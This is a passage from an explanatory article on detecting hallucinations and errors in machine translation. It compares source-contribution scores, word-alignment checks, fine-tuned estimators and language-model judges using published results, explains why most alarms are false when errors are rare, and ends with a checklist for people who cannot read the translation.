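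Detectors can also locate errors within a translation. Dale and colleagues tried taking each output word's log-probability given the real source and subtracting its log-probability given an empty one. The difference is the evidence term from Bayes' rule, calculated word by word. In well-supported languages, it located invented words better than the plain probability did, as we'd expect if the model would have written hallucinated words even without the source. Source contribution did better still, averaging 78 at word level for hallucinations, compared with 70 for OTTAWA.

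HalOmi is of limited use to anyone using a prompted language model. All its translations come from one dedicated translation model, and the settings banned repeated four-token sequences, so it is little help with detecting loops. Annotators also discarded garbled and wrong-language output. Deliberately induced errors can't replace HalOmi, because detectors rank differently on them. When Dale and colleagues weakened the link between the encoder and the decoder to provoke hallucinations, ALTI scored 83 and Seq-Logprob 72, whereas on natural errors Seq-Logprob had scored 79 and ALTI 74.

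### One added word

Vasileva and Sim compared two detectors on commercial and public data that included the small insertions typical of language models. The first was the company's quality estimator, which they had fine-tuned on artificial examples of added text in 13 language pairs. The second was a word aligner that flags two or more consecutive output words that match nothing in the source.

Precision is the share of alarms that were right, and recall is the share of errors that raised an alarm. Two of the test sets contained only errors, so precision is meaningless for them.

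| Test set | Errors | Estimator: precision | Recall | Alignment check: precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT 2024 outputs, mostly refusals and comments | 54 | 86% | 80% | 89% | 100% |
| Translations with added opening phrases | 695 | – | 22% | – | 100% |
| Additions found during post-editing | 22 | 100% | 36% | 95% | 95% |
| Hallucinations by dedicated models | 380 | – | 25% | – | 61% |
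| Faulty outputs from in-house development | 239 | 98% | 54% | 20% | 34% |
| Small insertions, English to Italian | 22 | 100% | 18% | 22% | 77% |

The WMT result makes both detectors look better than they are, because the errors came from segments that human raters scored 10 or less out of 100 and the good examples came from segments scored 100. Many real translations fall between those scores.

The estimator found only four of the 22 small insertions but raised no false alarms. A sentence with one unnecessary adjective is still a good translation by most standards, so a model trained to predict quality is unlikely to mark it down. The alignment check found 17, including the same four, but raised 59 false alarms among 175 translations without an insertion.

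According to Vasileva and Sim, the five errors that escaped both were one word long, such as "mozzafiato" (breathtaking), and the rule requires at least two. Their list of misses also includes "e luminoso" (and bright), which is two words long, so the aligner presumably linked "e" to something in the source. Lowering the minimum to one word produced too many false alarms, because good translations contain many single words with no exact counterpart.

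Many of the false alarms came from ordinary differences between the languages. For example, the Italian translation of "kids get 56 dinosaur-themed pieces" renders "get" as "avranno a disposizione" (will have at their disposal), and the aligner left some of these words unmatched. Only three of the 59 were helpful explanations the model had added, such as of an abbreviation. The problem is mostly imperfect alignment, which better aligners could reduce.

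### Asking a language model

A language model can act as judge, taking a prompt with the source, the translation and a list of error types and returning the errors it finds. This requires a model call per passage but can in principle find any kind of error, including a wrong name.

*Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (Gogoulou, Zahra and colleagues, 2025) tests language models as judges, giving each a source sentence and two translations and asking it to pick the one with an error. The errors included changed names, numbers and dates, as well as negations and additions. The best judges were Mixtral 8x7B and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, both open models. Averaged over six prompts, Mixtral's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.80 from French into English, 0.79 from English into German, and 0.82 from German into English. Llama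 3 scored 0.74, 0.78 and 0.77 on the same pairs.

A small entailment model scored 0.88, 0.73 and 0.78 on the same pairs using a fraction of the compute. It checks whether the translation follows from the source, so it misses omissions, since "it is cold" follows from "it is cold and wet". Checking whether the source follows from the translation would catch them.

Error rates varied between names, numbers, dates and the other types, but without a clear pattern. The wording of the prompt affected some judges' scores. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 0.46 from German into English when asked which translation was a hallucination, and 0.79 when asked which one supported the source. Choosing between translations is easier than the usual task, because a user normally has a single translation and doesn't know whether it contains an error.

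*Towards Reliable Machine Translation* (Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa, 2026) tested that harder task on English-to-German translations. Models had to label a single translation as having a serious error or not. The scores are Matthews correlation coefficients, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing.

| Model | SynCED-EnDe, partly artificial errors | WMT 2022 | WMT 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
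| GPT-4o, zero-shot | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o mini, fine-tuned | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| XLM-R-large, a fine-tuned encoder | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.46 |

GPT-4o looks almost perfect on the first set and poor on the last, which has subtler changes of meaning. Eight worked examples in the prompt raised its WMT 2021 score only to 0.35. Fine-tuning helped GPT-4o mini much more, though part of the fine-tuning data came from the same collections as the tests.

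Detectors trained on planted errors need the same caution. In *Fact over Fiction*, Obeysekara and Jayatilleke (2026) trained a detector for Sinhala-to-English translation by swapping names, changing numbers, reversing roles and otherwise damaging correct English. It reached an F1 of 0.841 at finding the damaged words. The detector does use the source, since its ability to pick out bad sentences fell to chance when the researchers shuffled or removed the Sinhala. But only about 3% of the damaged sentences started with a changed number, so the F1 score is weak evidence of how well it catches wrong numbers. The labels also count some harmless paraphrases as errors, which the researchers expect to cause false alarms in use.

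The most detailed comparison with people is by Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B mark errors as professional annotators do, and measured the overlap between the marks. On long passages from the 2023 WMT task, the F1 agreement was:

| Error type | Two humans | The four models with humans |
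|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | 0.37 | 0.32 to 0.37 |
| Omission | 0.36 | 0.06 to 0.30 |
| Addition | 0.26 | 0.11 to 0.21 |
| Untranslated text | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Non-translation | 0.17 | 0.00 |

"Non-translation" means text so garbled or unrelated to the source that individual errors can't be marked. The category is rare, and on the first test set no model agreed with the humans on it. On a second test set with 70 language pairs, the models' agreement scores were 0.06 to 0.09, compared with 0.05 between humans. The models are therefore unreliable judges of this category, and people aren't much better.

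The model judges failed worst on Egyptian Arabic. About 60% of the WMT 2025 translations into it were in Modern Standard Arabic instead. The prompt said to give zero to any translation in the wrong variety. Human annotators did so consistently, but the models gave these translations high scores because they were accurate. COMET has much the same problem with Russian and Ukrainian, but unlike COMET, the model judges had explicit instructions.

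Almaghout and colleagues also found that when the models gave the position of an error as character numbers, at least 80% of the positions didn't match the text the models had quoted. It is better to ask a judge for the quoted words and find them by search.

Judging single sentences is much harder than ranking translation systems. In *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, GPT-4o mini's scores for individual segments correlated only 0.16 with human scores under one clean prompt, partly because a badly formatted answer counted as zero. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may score translations more accurately.

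### Most alarms are false when errors are rare

Suppose a model translates 10,000 sentences and hallucinates in 10 of them. A detector finds 80% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 1% of good translations. It flags 8 of the 10 hallucinations and about 100 of the 9,990 good sentences, so only 8 of about 108 alarms, or 7%, are right. In general,

precision = r π / (r π + f (1 − π))

where π is the share of sentences with the error, r is the recall and f is the false-alarm rate. For half the alarms to be right in this example, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.08%.

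Even 80% recall with 1% false alarms is optimistic. If the detector's scores for good and bad translations followed two bell curves of equal width, OTTAWA's 91 for well-supported languages would mean a recall of about 33% at that false-alarm rate. Reaching 80% would mean flagging about 15% of the good sentences, or nearly 1,500 false alarms to catch 8 hallucinations.

In the WMT 2022 test in Chopra and colleagues' study, 951 of the 17,280 translations were bad. Judging from its published scores, GPT-4o caught nearly all of them but also flagged about 1,700 good translations, so roughly two-thirds of the translations it flagged were good.

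Such a detector is still useful for choosing what to read, since checking 108 sentences instead of 10,000 would uncover most of the hallucinations. Requiring two detectors to agree also reduces false alarms. If the second had the same rates and made its mistakes independently, both would flag about 6 hallucinations and 1 good sentence. The gain would be smaller in practice because real detectors share weaknesses, such as short inputs and rare words.

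If errors were common and the detector performed equally well, a much larger share of the flagged sentences would be bad. If 4,000 of the 10,000 sentences were bad, which is plausible for a language like Dinka, the same detector would flag 3,200 of them and only 60 good ones. But detectors for such languages are much worse, so the assumed rates would not hold.

### If you can't read the translation

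The order below starts with tests that take seconds and leave little room for doubt.

1. **Look at the shape.** Check that there is one translation, of about the expected length, with no comments around it. Count the paragraphs on both sides, and in a program check why the model stopped.
2. **Check the language and script.** Paste the text into a language identifier, a paragraph at a time. For a regional variety, name it in the request and ask a native speaker to read a sample, since automatic judges are poor at this.
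3. **Compare the numbers, dates and names.** Find each one from the source in the translation. In another alphabet, the digits are usually still recognisable. An online encyclopedia often has the accepted form of a title or name.
4. **Look for repetition and copied text.** Both are visible without knowing the language.
5. **Translate it back with a different system, sentence by sentence.** This shows missing clauses, added details and numbers attached to the wrong thing. The second system can also hide an error by replacing an odd phrase with a likely one, so a good back-translation is only moderate evidence.
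6. **Translate the source again.** If two attempts differ in meaning when translated back, at least one is wrong.
7. **Ask a different model for serious errors, and have it quote them.** Treat each one as a place to look. An empty list doesn't mean that the translation is correct.
8. **Pay someone who reads both languages** to check whatever could do harm, such as a dose or a contract term, even if every earlier check has passed.
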